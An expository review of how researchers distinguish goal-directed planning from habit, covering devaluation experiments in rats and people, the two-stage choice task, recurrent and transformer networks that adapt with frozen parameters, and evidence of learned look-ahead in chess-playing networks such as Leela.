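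An identical learner whose food had kept its value would make the same choices in this test, because it would receive no food either. The learner's switch after three presses is therefore a response to the missing food, not to devaluation. This is why Adams and Dickinson needed a control group.

The third agent is a policy with frozen parameters that presses the lever with probability 0.95, and will still do so after a thousand unrewarded presses. Of these agents, it is closest to habit as described in *Re-aligning models of habitual and goal-directed decision-making*. In that paper, Miller, Ludvig and colleagues argue that habits may form simply because someone repeats an action, without any stored estimate of reward. In their simulation, action A was rewarded half the time and action B never was, until the two swapped after 1,000 trials. The goal-directed part of the agent soon favoured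 B. The habit part continued to favour A until the agent had been choosing B consistently for some time, whereas a frozen policy would never switch.

The last agent is a goal-conditioned policy, which means it receives the current goal as part of its input, here the current values of the two foods. It presses the lever when the values are 1.0 and 0.8, and pulls the chain when the first value drops to 0. It switches immediately, in one forward pass, although its parameters are also frozen.

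| Agent | The lever's food becomes worthless | The lever and chain swap foods |
|---|---|---|
| Model-based | Switches at once | Switches once it has corrected its model |
| Model-free | Switches after three unrewarded presses | Relearns the values from reward |
| Frozen policy | Never switches | Never switches |
| Frozen goal-conditioned policy | Switches at once | Never switches, unless its input shows the swap |

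### What a goal-conditioned policy shows by passing

The goal-conditioned policy passes the devaluation test as clearly as the model-based agent. Its choice depends on what the food is worth now, so by the psychologists' definition it isn't acting out of habit. The goal input also works much like a desire, because changing it changes the behaviour in the appropriate direction.

It is less clear that the policy has anything like a belief about what the lever causes. Training could have left it with just two rules: press the lever if its food is worth more, and pull the chain otherwise. These rules arguably contain the belief, since they connect the worth of each food with the action that produces it, but the connection is fixed. If the lever and the chain swap foods, the policy will choose the wrong one whenever one food is worth more, and no number of bad outcomes will correct it. A model-based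 agent can correct its record of what each action produces and then use that record for any goal. If a belief has to be something the agent can revise and combine with different desires, the two rules don't qualify.

An agent's training history also affects what we can conclude when it passes the test. Adams and Dickinson taught their rats to press before giving them the aversion, so the rats had to combine two separate lessons. Designers usually train a goal-conditioned policy on many different goals, and it may have already practised with a worthless food. If so, its success is what Heyes and Dickinson would expect of a response that is well adapted to its normal environment. Rats could also pass without combining the two lessons if the experimenter simply let them eat their fill, because they might work less for any food when full. Giving them an aversion to only one of two foods rules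 out that explanation.

A harder test would use combinations of goal and situation that never occurred in training. With 100 goals and 100 starting points, there are 10,000 combinations. If a policy has practised 1,000 of them and acts correctly in the other 9,000, it can't have memorised those answers. It could still be using a simple rule, such as moving towards the goal, which works everywhere in an open field but fails when a wall is in the way. If the policy also goes around new walls, it must be using information about which routes are open, though it may not be predicting and comparing their outcomes.

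### Wanting an outcome and being able to control it

In *Agency and goal-directed choice*, Liljeholm (2021) argues that theories of goal-directed choice conflate contingency with reward. The model-based formula combines what an action brings about with what the agent currently wants, so the resulting value can obscure how much control the agent has.

Suppose someone equally hungry and thirsty has to choose between two rooms, each with two buttons. Every button works 80% of the time. In the mixed room, one button gives food and the other gives water. In the food room, both give food. All four buttons have the same value now, so the formula gives no reason to prefer either room. But after a large meal, the person will want water, and only the mixed room has a button for it.

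Liljeholm measures this control by instrumental divergence, the difference between the outcome probabilities of the available actions:

$$ID = \frac{1}{2}\sum_o T_1(o)\log\frac{T_1(o)}{T^*(o)} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_o T_2(o)\log\frac{T_2(o)}{T^*(o)}$$

$T_1$ and $T_2$ are the outcome probabilities for the two actions, and $T^*$ is their average. With logarithms to base 2, the mixed room scores 0.8 and the food room scores 0, regardless of what the person wants at the time. People seem to care about this kind of control. Norton and Liljeholm had people choose between gambling environments, and a model that treated divergence as an additional reward predicted their choices better than models based on money alone.

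This is a good objection to using an action's value as a measure of agency, but it is weaker against the belief and desire criteria, which separate knowledge of what an action does from the value of its outcome. Divergence also doesn't identify why an agent acts. In the mixed room, an agent with a frozen policy has two buttons with very different effects, but it would keep pressing the food button while dying of thirst. Liljeholm doesn't offer divergence as a complete theory of agency, and it works better as a condition that makes goal-directed choice worthwhile.

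### Trying to give people habits

Habits are easy to find in daily life. In one field experiment that de Wit and colleagues describe, people with a strong habit of eating popcorn at the cinema ate stale popcorn there, but not in a meeting room. Researchers have found it much harder to produce a habit in the laboratory by repetition.

Tricomi and colleagues succeeded in reproducing the behaviour of Adams's rats in people in 2009. They had 31 people press keys for two snacks while lying in a brain scanner, 16 of them on one day and 15 over three days. Each person then ate one of the snacks until it no longer appealed. Afterwards, people who had trained for one day pressed less for that snack, but those who had trained for three days kept pressing, as the rats had.

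De Wit and her co-authors tried to produce the same effect in five experiments between 2011 and 2016. Two of the experiments copied the snack task, without the scanner. In the others, people pressed pedals to avoid shocks or noises, or pressed keys to earn coins. The researchers devalued these outcomes by disconnecting an electrode, removing an earphone or telling people that some coins now lost points.

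| Outcome | People | Shorter training | Longer training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding a shock | 74 | 2 trials per signal | 33 trials per signal |
| Avoiding a noise | 72 | 4 trials per signal | 48 or 96 trials per signal |
| Earning coins | 43 | 32 trials per signal | 160 trials per signal |
| Snacks, New York | 64 | 1,897 presses on average | 8,642 presses on average |
| Snacks, Amsterdam | 51 | 2,105 presses on average | 11,407 presses on average |

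In all five experiments, people responded less for the devalued outcome, and longer training did not reliably weaken this effect. In the shock experiment, responses fell by 74% for the harmless signal and by 2% for the signal that still predicted a shock. In the noise experiment, people with 48 trials per signal seemed slightly less sensitive to devaluation than people with 4, but those with 96 did not. For the coin and snack experiments, the data were about four times as probable under a model in which longer training made no difference to sensitivity as under one in which it did.

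People may still have formed some habits in these experiments. Some responses to devalued outcomes remained in every experiment, especially with the snacks, and a few days may be too short for a habit to form fully. De Wit and her co-authors cite a diary study in which a new habit took 66 days on average to form. The snack experiments also differed slightly from the original. People who trained for three days heard every morning that they could stop pressing if they wanted no more food, whereas Tricomi's participants heard this only on the first day. The noise and stress of the scanner in Tricomi's experiment might also have encouraged habits.

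Two later replications make those explanations less likely. Pool and colleagues repeated the snack experiment at several sites, and Gera and colleagues repeated it in a scanner. Neither team found that longer training made people less sensitive to devaluation. But in both studies, most people barely adjusted their pressing after either amount of training, and both teams suggested that a single day was enough to form a habit.

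In *The evaluation of devaluation*, Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) offer the simpler explanation that many of these people still wanted the snack, since someone who is full can still collect sweets for later. To rule this out, the researchers used money. They had 107 people press keys for pictures of diamonds and gold bars, both of which added to their pay, and then announced that one of the two would reduce it. Of the 55 people who had trained for one day, 31 clearly adjusted, as did 40 of the 52 who had trained for three days, so longer training didn't make people less flexible.

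The less the devaluation had worked on people, judging by how much they still liked the devalued picture, the less they adjusted their pressing (correlation 0.32). The researchers also reanalysed data from Pool's and Gera's teams and found similar correlations of 0.20 and 0.28. These correlations are weak, so unsuccessful devaluation probably explains only part of the apparent habits. But someone may keep pressing because they still want the outcome.

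Contingency degradation experiments haven't shown that longer training produces habits in people either. Molinero and colleagues had 50 people respond to shapes on a screen for coins over three days, with 24 two-minute training blocks for one shape and 6 for another. At first, responding raised the chance of coins from 0 to 0.6. The researchers then made coins arrive with probability 0.9 when people did nothing. Average response rates fell from 0.90 to 0.38 for the heavily trained shape and from 0.88 to 0.36 for the other. Two further experiments also found no effect of longer training.

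Tests under time pressure give clearer results. Hardwick and colleagues reported in 2019 that people produced habitual responses when they had to react very quickly but chose correctly when they had longer to prepare. In *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits* (2025), people switched between two sets of learned responses. Longer practice biased them towards the more practised set when they answered within about half a second to a second, but the bias had almost gone in answers that took 2.5 to 3 seconds. So people with a habit can still pass the devaluation test if they have enough time to override the habit.

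Repetition can also have an effect without a strict time limit when people train outside the laboratory. In *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* (2023), people trained on a phone app, and longer training made them less sensitive to devaluation. However, those who engaged most with the app were more likely to remain goal-directed, even though they had more practice and more rewards.

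In an exploratory analysis, the same researchers found that people who relied more on model-free learning tended to be goal-directed, although the usual pairing of model-free learning with habit predicts the opposite. In two studies that de Wit and her co-authors cite, estimates of model-based learning from a two-stage choice task predicted how well people adjusted to devaluation, but estimates of model-free learning did not. These findings are hard to reconcile with the idea that habits are simply model-free learning.

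## A two-stage choice task done by people and by a trained network

A devaluation experiment usually gives one result per person or rat, because the outcome loses its value only once. In *Model-based influences on humans’ choices and striatal prediction errors*, Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011) designed a task in which outcomes keep gaining and losing value, so hundreds of choices can provide evidence of how someone chooses.

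### The task and its most informative trial

Each trial has two stages. The person first chooses between two options, A and B. Option A leads to a pink screen 70% of the time and a blue screen 30% of the time, and option B does the reverse. Each screen offers two further options, and each of the four second-stage options has its own chance of paying money. Those chances drift slowly and independently between 25% and 75%, while the chances of reaching each screen from A or B stay fixed.

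Model-free and model-based learners react differently when an option leads to its less common screen. Suppose a learner values every option at 0.5 and moves a value halfway towards each new result (a learning rate of 0.5). It chooses A, lands on the blue screen, picks an option there and wins, which counts as 1.

A model-free learner credits the win to A:

$$Q(A) = 0.5 + 0.5\,(1 - 0.5) = 0.75$$

B is still worth 0.5, so the learner chooses A again.

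A model-based learner credits the win to the option it picked on the blue screen. That option rises to 0.75, while the options on the pink screen are still worth 0.5. The learner then works out the value of A and B from where each is likely to lead:

$$Q(A) = 0.7 \times 0.5 + 0.3 \times 0.75 = 0.575$$

$$Q(B) = 0.3 \times 0.5 + 0.7 \times 0.75 = 0.675$$

It switches to B, which is the better way of getting back to the blue screen.

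The same arithmetic gives the values after all four kinds of trial, here for a simpler version of the task with only one option per screen:

| After choosing A | Model-free values | Model-based values |
|---|---|---|
| Usual screen, win | A 0.75, B 0.50: repeat | A 0.675, B 0.575: repeat |
| Usual screen, no win | A 0.25, B 0.50: switch | A 0.325, B 0.425: switch |
| Unusual screen, win | A 0.75, B 0.50: repeat | A 0.575, B 0.675: switch |
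| Unusual screen, no win | A 0.25, B 0.50: switch | A 0.425, B 0.325: repeat |

The model-free learner's next choice depends only on whether it won. For the model-based learner, winning has the opposite effect if its first choice led to an unusual screen. Real choices are noisier than this, so researchers compare how often people repeat their first choice after each kind of trial.

Daw and colleagues had 17 people each do 201 trials in a brain scanner. They told people that each first option led mainly to one screen, without saying which, and gave them 50 practice trials. People were more likely to repeat a choice after a win, as a model-free learner would be. But the effect of winning also depended on whether the choice had led to its usual screen, which a model-free learner would ignore. This dependence was clear in 10 of the 17 people.

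The researchers then fitted a model that runs both kinds of learning side by side and chooses by a weighted average of their values. The median weights were 61% model-free and 39% model-based. People varied a lot, and the model-based weight ranged from 29% to 59% for the middle half of them.

The brain scans suggested that the two systems may not be fully separate. Neuroscientists had linked activity in the ventral striatum, a region deep in the brain, to the prediction errors of model-free learning (the differences between expected and actual reward). Daw and colleagues found that this activity also reflected model-based predictions, more strongly in people whose choices were more model-based. They suggest, as one possibility, that model-based predictions help train a model-free system, which can then repeat the model-based system's choices without planning again.

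### Whether the mixture is real

A person who plans with a mistaken model of the task can look partly model-free. Suppose someone doesn't trust that the 70% and 30% are fixed, and revises them heavily after each trial. When A leads to the blue screen, they raise their estimate of the chance that A leads there from 0.3 to 0.86. After the win, they value A at 0.14 × 0.5 + 0.86 × 0.75 = 0.715, above B's 0.675. They repeat A, as a model-free learner would, but they chose it by working out where A leads. In simulations by Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015), in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*, a purely model-based agent with such volatile estimates also responded more to winning itself than to the combination of win and screen.

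Such misunderstandings seem to be common. The blog post *Model-free or muddled models in the two stage task?* describes how researchers studying habits with a two-stage task got results that neither model-free nor model-based learning could explain, and concluded that people had misunderstood the task. When they replaced the abstract symbols and probabilities in the instructions with a story about causes and effects in a physical system, all evidence of model-free learning disappeared. The resulting paper, *Humans primarily use model-based inference in the two-stage task* (Hare and Feher da Silva, 2020), concludes that people given more detailed instructions choose in a mainly model-based way, with little or no simple model-free influence.

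This result makes it hard to treat the 61% figure as a measurement of a habit system, since changing the instructions should not remove a system that runs automatically on reward. But it doesn't prove that people have no such system, because clear instructions might help them overrule their habits. Castro Rodrigues et al. (2022) describe the finding more cautiously, as an increase in model-based influence relative to model-free influence.

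Apparent model-free learning could also come from planning in larger units. If a person treats "A, then the left-hand option" as a single action, a win gives them a reason to repeat the whole sequence, starting with A, whichever screen came up in between. Akam and colleagues note that other researchers have proposed this explanation.

People also had little reason to plan in the original task. In simulations by Akam and colleagues, the best model-based agent won on 55.7% of trials and the best model-free agent on 55.8%, while choosing at random at both stages won 50%. A person could therefore choose in a model-free way without winning less often, and you couldn't tell from their choices whether they could have planned. Held, Lesage and colleagues (2025), in *When models matter*, report that the demands of the environment guide which strategy people use.

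In 2020, Anne Collins and Jeffrey Cockburn warned more broadly against mapping two families of algorithms too confidently onto two mental processes. They argued that learning and decision-making have many components, and that dividing them into two can distort the questions researchers ask. In the two-stage task, for example, the weighted-average model has only one number for the balance between the two systems, so a wrong belief about the task, a preference for whole sequences or a lapse of memory can only appear as some amount of model-free or model-based learning.

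### A network that adapts with frozen parameters

Wang, Kurth-Nelson and Botvinick (2018) trained a recurrent network on a version of the task with one option on each second-stage screen. Each first choice led to its usual screen 80% of the time. One screen gave a reward with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1, and these probabilities had a 2.5% chance of swapping on each trial. The network had 48 units. At every step it received what was on the screen, its last action and the last reward.

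The researchers trained the network for 10,000 episodes of 100 trials with a model-free algorithm, then froze its parameters and ran 300 more episodes. After an unusual screen, the network tended to switch its choice if it had won and repeat it if it had not. This is the model-based pattern, with no sign of the model-free influence that Daw and colleagues had found in people. Eight copies of the network, trained from different random starting points, all behaved in much the same way.

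This network has frozen parameters, like the policy in the lever example, but it also has a memory, so its choices can depend on what has happened so far. It changes its choice within a trial or two, whereas the lever policy would press the same lever after a thousand failures. The network's units copy their internal state from one step to the next, and learned gates control how much of the old state to keep, what new information to add and what to pass to the output.

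Training favoured using the memory because a fixed preference would win only half the time on average. An agent that always chose A would win 74% of the time while the pink screen was the good one (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1) and 26% of the time while it was not. To do better, the network had to carry forward information about recent wins and losses. In an earlier version of the experiment, reported in *Learning to reinforcement learn* (Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2016), the network performed at chance when it was not given its last reward as an input.

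A memory that tracks the probability that blue is the good screen, or something close to it, is enough to decide between A and B. Suppose an ideal observer starts with this probability at 0.5. A win on the blue screen raises it to 0.9, and allowing for a possible swap lowers it to 0.88. A second win on blue raises it to about 0.96 by the start of the next trial. If blue then gives no reward, the probability falls only to 0.73, so the observer should still aim for blue. After a single win, the same failure would have lowered it from 0.88 to 0.45, and the observer should aim for pink.

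A related task provides some direct evidence that such networks keep track of a hidden fact like this. Wang and colleagues trained a network to respond to two targets, only one of which was rewarded, and occasionally swapped which one it was. The network's activity at the start of each trial fell into two clusters, depending on which target was currently rewarded. After a trial that revealed a swap, the activity jumped from one cluster to the other.

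The researchers also compared the network's prediction errors with those of a model-based planner. The planner's errors accounted for 89% of the variation in the network's, while the part distinctive to a model-free learner's errors accounted for almost none. But this planner itself worked by estimating which screen was the good one, so the close match is good evidence that the network keeps a similar estimate and much weaker evidence that it works out where A and B lead each time it chooses.

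### How a fixed rule can imitate planning

Akam and colleagues had already shown in 2015 that agents can produce the model-based pattern without predicting where their choices lead. In some versions of the task, even an ordinary model-free learner can appear to do so because of a statistical side effect. When such a learner strongly prefers an option, that option is usually the correct one. Correct choices produce more wins on usual screens and more losses on unusual ones than incorrect choices do. Those two kinds of trial therefore include more cases in which the learner already had a strong preference, which is why it repeats its choice.

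This effect is very weak in the task Daw and colleagues used, but strong in versions with more predictable screens and rewards. Researchers can correct for it by including in their analysis whether each choice was correct. *A note on the analysis of two-stage task results* (Feher da Silva and Hare, 2018) also shows that small changes in design can make purely model-free agents produce the supposedly model-based pattern.

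A smarter agent can pass even the corrected analysis. It treats the last trial's result as a cue, much as a driver treats a traffic light, and learns from reward which choice to make after each cue. In the coloured version of the task, it ends up with four rules:

| Last trial | Next choice |
|---|---|
| Win on pink | A |
| No win on pink | B |
| Win on blue | B |
| No win on blue | A |

After the trial in which choosing A led to blue and a win, this agent chooses B, just as the planner does. It has learned that choosing B after a win on blue tends to be rewarded, but it never works out that B usually leads to blue. Once it has learned the four rules, it can follow them as a habit, and it gets more reward than an ordinary model-free learner.

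This agent's weakness is that it remembers only the last trial. A planner updates its values gradually, so a win three or four trials ago still has some influence on its current choice. Wang and colleagues measured how strongly each of several past trials predicted their network's current choice. The influence of past trials faded gradually, as it does for a planner and as Miller, Botvinick and Brody had found in rats, so the network isn't just following the four rules.

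Akam and colleagues' other imitator does not have this weakness. It keeps a running estimate of which screen is the good one, as the ideal observer does, and follows two fixed rules: choose A when pink is probably good, and B when blue is. In their simulations, it earned about as much as the planner, and past trials influenced its choices in much the same way as the planner's. The frozen network plausibly works like this too. It had 10,000 episodes to learn the two rules, which were never wrong in the situations it encountered. Wang and colleagues acknowledged in 2016 that their result was open to other interpretations, and cited Akam's paper.

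People may learn such rules too. A demanding second task normally makes people's choices less model-based, which suggests that planning takes effort, but this interference disappears after a lot of extra training. Akam and colleagues suggest people may by then have replaced planning with fixed responses to a hidden state. They doubt this explains most human results, since people in the usual experiment do only about 200 trials and know how the task works before they start.

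The imitation objection also applies to language models. *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3* (2022) gave GPT-3 the two-stage task in a written prompt. GPT-3's answers followed the model-based pattern, and the study took this as a sign of deliberate, model-based choice. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) examines Centaur, a language model trained to predict what people choose in psychology experiments. It argues that any agent that can do the two-stage task needs a way to learn from feedback, a memory, and a mechanism that evaluates first choices using the structure of the task. The last requirement is too strong if it means predicting where each choice leads, because an agent with two fixed rules does the task just as well.

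### Swapping where the choices lead

With enough data, researchers can sometimes tell a planner from an imitator by fitting a model of each to the choices. Akam and colleagues did this with simulated agents, but the differences were small even with 10 sessions of 10,000 trials. Researchers can collect that much data more easily from networks than from people. But model fitting can't distinguish the two if the planner estimates which screen is good in the same way as the imitator, because both would then favour the same choice on every trial.

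A better test is to change where the choices lead. Suppose A now leads to blue 70% of the time and B leads to pink just as often, while blue is still worth 0.75 and pink 0.5. Once a planner has learned about the change, it values A at 0.675 and B at 0.575, and chooses A. An agent with the fixed rule "if blue is good, choose B" keeps choosing B, which now usually leads to pink. Like the goal-conditioned policy after the lever and the chain swapped foods, it has no separate record of where each choice leads that it could correct.

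*The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection* uses a task that includes such swaps. The swaps make habit-like imitation much harder. They also let researchers separate brain activity that predicts the next state from activity that predicts reward, because state and reward no longer go together.

As with devaluation, passing this test is convincing only if the agent hasn't practised for it. A network trained on many swaps could learn to distinguish four situations, defined by which screen is good and which choice leads to which screen, and learn one response for each. Akam and colleagues point out that this would be much more complicated than the original rule, because the agent would have to combine where it had won with which choices had led where. A network could still learn to do this with enough training. Wang and colleagues kept the connection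 between choices and screens fixed throughout training, so a swap would have been new to their network. Adapting to one would have been strong evidence that the network could revise what it knew about the effects of its actions.

The line between planner and imitator is also less sharp than the test suggests. Akam and colleagues regard the estimate of which screen is good as a form of world model, though it doesn't predict what an action will lead to. They compare using it to the habit of a commuter who once had to plan a route to work but now only checks whether it is rush hour and takes the route that works best then. The commuter still travels in order to get to work and changes route for a good reason, but no longer does means-end reasoning about the route. If a road were closed, they would have to plan again.

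### Transformers that learn a new maze in one pass

More recent work has looked inside networks that adapt in this way. Fang and Rajan (2025), in *From Memories to Maps*, trained a small three-layer transformer to find rewards in unfamiliar mazes. It read a record of someone exploring the maze, followed by its current location, and gave its next move in a single forward pass. Its parameters stayed fixed during testing. Unlike Wang's network, which learned from reward, it learned from the correct moves that the researchers supplied for each location.

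In a 5-by-5 grid, one encounter with the reward in the record was usually enough for the network to go almost straight to it. Even when the record contained only a roundabout path, the network took a shorter route in over 60% of tests, compared with 2% for random moves. These routes often passed through squares the network had never seen. Judged by behaviour alone, the network appears to plan its route using a map.

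Fang and Rajan found that the network did not plan a route at the moment of choice. Planning one would require the parts of the record that describe the squares along the way, but the network still chose correctly when the researchers blocked its access to those parts. It relied mostly on information about places near its current location and near the reward. A probe could also recover the network's position and the direction of the reward from its activations. The researchers conclude that the network arranges the squares by their positions in space, computes the angle to the reward and moves that way, which is enough in an open grid.

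They also tested mazes shaped like branching trees, with 127 locations, where heading straight for the reward doesn't work. The network had to choose the left or right branch only at the six locations on the path from the entrance to the reward. From almost anywhere else, the best move was back towards the entrance. The network marked the parts of the record that lay on the path to the reward. These marks became readable first in the parts closest to the reward and farthest from it, and in later layers in the parts in between. To choose a move, the network looked up whether its current location was on the marked path and, if so, which branch to take. Otherwise, it went back towards the entrance.

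A test that restricted what the last layer could use supported this explanation. The network chose just as well when that layer could use only the parts of the record that involved the network's current location and lay on the marked path. It did worse when the layer could use only parts off the path.

The network connects most of the steps while processing the record, so when it chooses, it only has to look up the result. Fang and Rajan place this method outside both standard categories because the network neither stores a useful value for every location nor traces a route when it chooses. A probe could read values reliably only within two or three steps of the reward. The method resembles Sutton and Barto's background planning, in which an agent works things out in advance, but here the preparation and the choice both take place within one forward pass.

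Earlier studies, including one by Wang and colleagues in 2016, inferred a kind of model-based planning from behaviour, but Fang and Rajan reached a different conclusion. The networks, training methods and tasks were all different, so we can't infer from the transformer's method how the recurrent network made its choices. Fang and Rajan accept that training might produce more conventional planning in other settings. But their grid results show how a network can take a sensible route that neither it nor the explorer in its record has taken before, without comparing routes.

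## Chess moves chosen without search

Chess engines traditionally choose moves by searching through possible continuations and comparing the positions they lead to. Researchers have also trained neural networks to play well without search, using moves or scores produced by an engine that does search. Like the maze transformer, such a network reproduces some of the results of planning. It may have stored those results in compressed form, or it may do some planning of its own between input and output.

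### How AlphaZero turns search into a policy

DeepMind's AlphaZero, introduced in 2017, learned chess by playing against itself. It combines a neural network with a search program. For any position, the network gives each legal move a probability (its policy) and predicts the result of the game (its value). The program uses both to decide which continuations to explore.

This kind of search is called Monte Carlo tree search. In each simulation, the program follows a line of moves until it reaches a position it has not yet evaluated. The network evaluates that position, and the program adds the result to a running average for every move along the line. At each step of the line, the program picks the move with the highest total of

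$$Q + c\,P\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1+n}$$

Here $Q$ is the move's average result so far, $P$ is its probability under the policy, $N$ is the number of simulations that have passed through the position, $n$ is the number that tried this move, and $c$ sets how much the program explores.

Suppose $c$ is 1 and the program has run 100 simulations from the current position. The network gives move A a probability of 0.6, and A has averaged 0.50 over 59 visits, so its total is 0.50 + 0.6 × 10/60 = 0.60. The network gives move B a probability of only 0.1, but B has averaged 0.60 over 4 visits, so its total is 0.60 + 0.1 × 10/5 = 0.80. The next simulation therefore tries B. If B keeps doing well, it will collect most of the visits, even though the network preferred A.

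The engine then plays the move with the most visits. As Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) explain in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, training adjusts the policy to match each move's share of the visits and the value to match the game's final result. If B received 280 of 400 visits and A 100, the policy's targets are 0.70 for B and 0.25 for A. When a similar position comes up again, the network favours B immediately, and the next search starts from a better guess.

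Training therefore moves part of the search's work into the network's parameters. But the targets contain only each move's share of the search's visits, not the lines of play the search explored, so the network must reach similar answers from the position alone, using whatever computation its layers can carry out.

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, compared AlphaZero with and without search. They did the same for Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine that follows AlphaZero's design. The ratings come from a tournament between engines:

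| Engine | Rating, policy alone | Rating, 400 simulations | Puzzles solved, policy alone | Puzzles solved, 400 simulations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1777 | 2470 | 56.1% | 95.6% |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2292 | 2858 | 88.6% | 99.6% |

Search still adds more than 500 points to either engine, so the policies have absorbed only part of what it can find.

In *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, Beren Millidge distinguishes direct from amortised optimisers. A direct optimiser computes the best response when it meets a situation, as tree search does. An amortised optimiser has already learned a mapping from situations to answers. Learning the mapping takes a lot of computation, but each answer then takes only a forward pass, so the initial computation is spread over many uses. A tree search program needs only the rules of chess and a great deal of computing time, while an amortised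 player has to learn from millions of games. Millidge treats AlphaGo, AlphaZero's predecessor, as a hybrid, because its learned policy and value guide a direct search.

The label "amortised", like "model-free", does not specify what a network computes when it chooses. Millidge notes that for some problems, a network may best produce the right answer by solving the problem directly within its layers. Millidge doubts that current networks can do this very powerfully, because a forward pass has a fixed length and no built-in support for branching.

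### A transformer trained on Stockfish's scores

Ruoss and colleagues tested how well a network could play chess using only what it had learned in training, without search. They took 10 million games from the website Lichess and used Stockfish 16, a very strong chess engine that uses search, to estimate the chance of winning after each legal move. Stockfish spent 50 milliseconds on each estimate, so computing all 15.3 billion one at a time would have taken about 24 years.

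The paper's largest transformer trained on these scores has 270 million parameters and 16 layers. It takes in a position and one legal move, and predicts the chance of winning after that move. To choose a move, a short program runs the network once for every legal move, about 30 times in a typical position, and picks the move with the highest prediction. The player therefore compares its options but never generates a sequence of moves. It works like the rat that compared stored action values, except that the network has to produce values for positions that were not in its training data.

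The network learned purely by imitation, without playing games or being rewarded for winning during training. It gives higher scores to winning moves because it learned to predict Stockfish's scores, which are higher for those moves.

In blitz games (a few minutes per player) against people on Lichess, the network reached a rating of 2895, which Ruoss and colleagues describe as grandmaster level. It also solved 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles, almost as many as AlphaZero with search. Only 1.33% of the puzzle positions had appeared in the training data, so the network can't have solved most of them by remembering the position.

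The same network was rated only 2299 against other programs on Lichess. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that people resign lost games while programs play on, that ratings from the two groups of opponents aren't comparable, and that programs may punish occasional tactical mistakes more severely. In *Beyond Search-Imitation*, Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) avoid the word "grandmaster" for networks of this kind. They point out that online ratings are well above in-person ratings, and that nobody has tested these networks in slow games.

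The network receives only the current position, so it can't tell whether a position has occurred before and can allow a draw by repetition. It also has trouble finishing games it is winning. The training data gave every forced checkmate a winning chance of 100%, so training didn't teach the network to prefer a mate in three moves to a mate in five. It can start on one winning plan and switch to another on the next move, without completing either. A person reasoning from ends to means would choose moves that bring the win closer, whereas the network's moves may only keep the win available.

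The researchers worked around this problem by letting Stockfish choose the move whenever the network's top five moves all scored above 99% and Stockfish also rated them as winning. In games against people and other programs, the network therefore had help from search, but only in positions it had nearly won.

### Signs of look-ahead in Leela

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) investigates whether a Leela policy network with 15 layers and 109 million parameters plans internally. The network learned from the search results of an earlier Leela model. It assigns a probability to every legal move in a position in one forward pass, and the researchers used it without a search program. It keeps separate activations for each of the 64 squares, so the researchers could look for information about a move in the activations for the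 square where the move ends.

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* uses positions chosen to be hard to judge at a glance. From 900,000 Lichess puzzles, it removes those that a weaker Leela network could solve and keeps those that the main network solved, which leaves about 22,500. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White then moves a rook to h4, which is checkmate. Counting each player's turn as one move, the rook move is the third. If the network looks ahead, information about h4 should affect its choice of the knight move.

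To test this, the researchers made a slightly altered version of each position, for example by adding or removing a piece. They chose changes that strongly affected the main network's choice but had little effect on the weaker network, so that the difference would involve more than simple visual features. They then ran the main network on the original position, but replaced the activations for one square in one layer with those from the altered position.

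In the middle layers, replacing the activations on the third move's destination square had an unusually large effect. At layer 10, it lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. The largest effect from any other square, excluding the altered square and the first move's destination, averaged only 0.55.

They also found a route by which this information reaches the first move. An attention head carries information between positions in a transformer, and here each position is a square on the board. One head in layer 12 often linked the third move's destination to the first move's destination. Setting that one link to zero lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, a much larger effect than removing the head's other 4,095 links together.

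Other heads link squares that a particular piece can move between, such as squares a knight's move apart. In puzzles that continued after the third move, the researchers stopped the heads for the relevant piece from carrying information out of that move's destination square. In 60% of these puzzles, the log odds of the correct first move fell by at least 1.5. So the network seems to use what the piece could do from a square it has not yet reached.

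Finally, the researchers trained a probe, a simple classifier that takes a network's activations as input. Given the first move's destination, it identified the third move's destination with 92% accuracy. The same kind of probe reached only 15% on a network with random parameters, so the probe wasn't computing the answer by itself.

Together, the interventions are good evidence that Leela looks ahead in these positions, because changing its information about a future move changes the move it chooses now. They don't show that Leela runs a general search algorithm, because Jenner and colleagues tested one line of play per puzzle and did not test whether the network compares several. They found no similarly large effect for the opponent's reply. They also selected positions that favour look-ahead. In 83% of their puzzles, compared with 47% of the original puzzles, the opponent's reply lands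 on the same square as the first move, usually because it captures a sacrificed piece. The effects were weaker in the other positions.

### Longer lines and alternative moves

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended these tests to longer sequences of moves. Interventions on the fifth move's destination square also affected the first move in most types of puzzle. A probe could predict the seventh move's destination better than chance, but with low accuracy.

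The layer-12 head seemed to carry information back from the fifth move as well as from the third. It responded to how the destination squares in a sequence were related, whether this pattern came early or late. One would expect a calculation to reuse one operation at several depths. But the mechanisms also varied with the type of position. The layer-12 head mattered more when the line ended in checkmate, while another head was more active in other positions.

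Cruz also selected 609 puzzles in which the network gave about half its probability to each of two good first moves. Disrupting the third move of one line often made the network more likely to start the other line. Cruz takes this as evidence that the network considers alternatives, but the same result would follow if the network calculated support for each move separately and converted the totals into probabilities at the end. The probabilities have to add up to 1, so reducing support for one move raises the other's probability. Cruz accepts that the experiments can't determine whether the network is planning or using sophisticated pattern matching.

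### Correct moves that later layers override

Even if look-ahead finds the right move, the network can still play a different one. Sandmann and colleagues studied the same Leela network by reading out the move it would choose if its later layers added nothing. The playing strength of these moves rose unevenly with depth, from a rating of 351 at the input to 1082 after eleven layers and 2268 after all fifteen.

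The preferred move often changed from layer to layer. In one puzzle, the network first favoured queen moves, then captures, then checks. At layer 12 it favoured a quiet rook move, and only the final output favoured the correct knight sacrifice. Early layers seem to favour moves that look promising in general, and later layers take more of the position into account.

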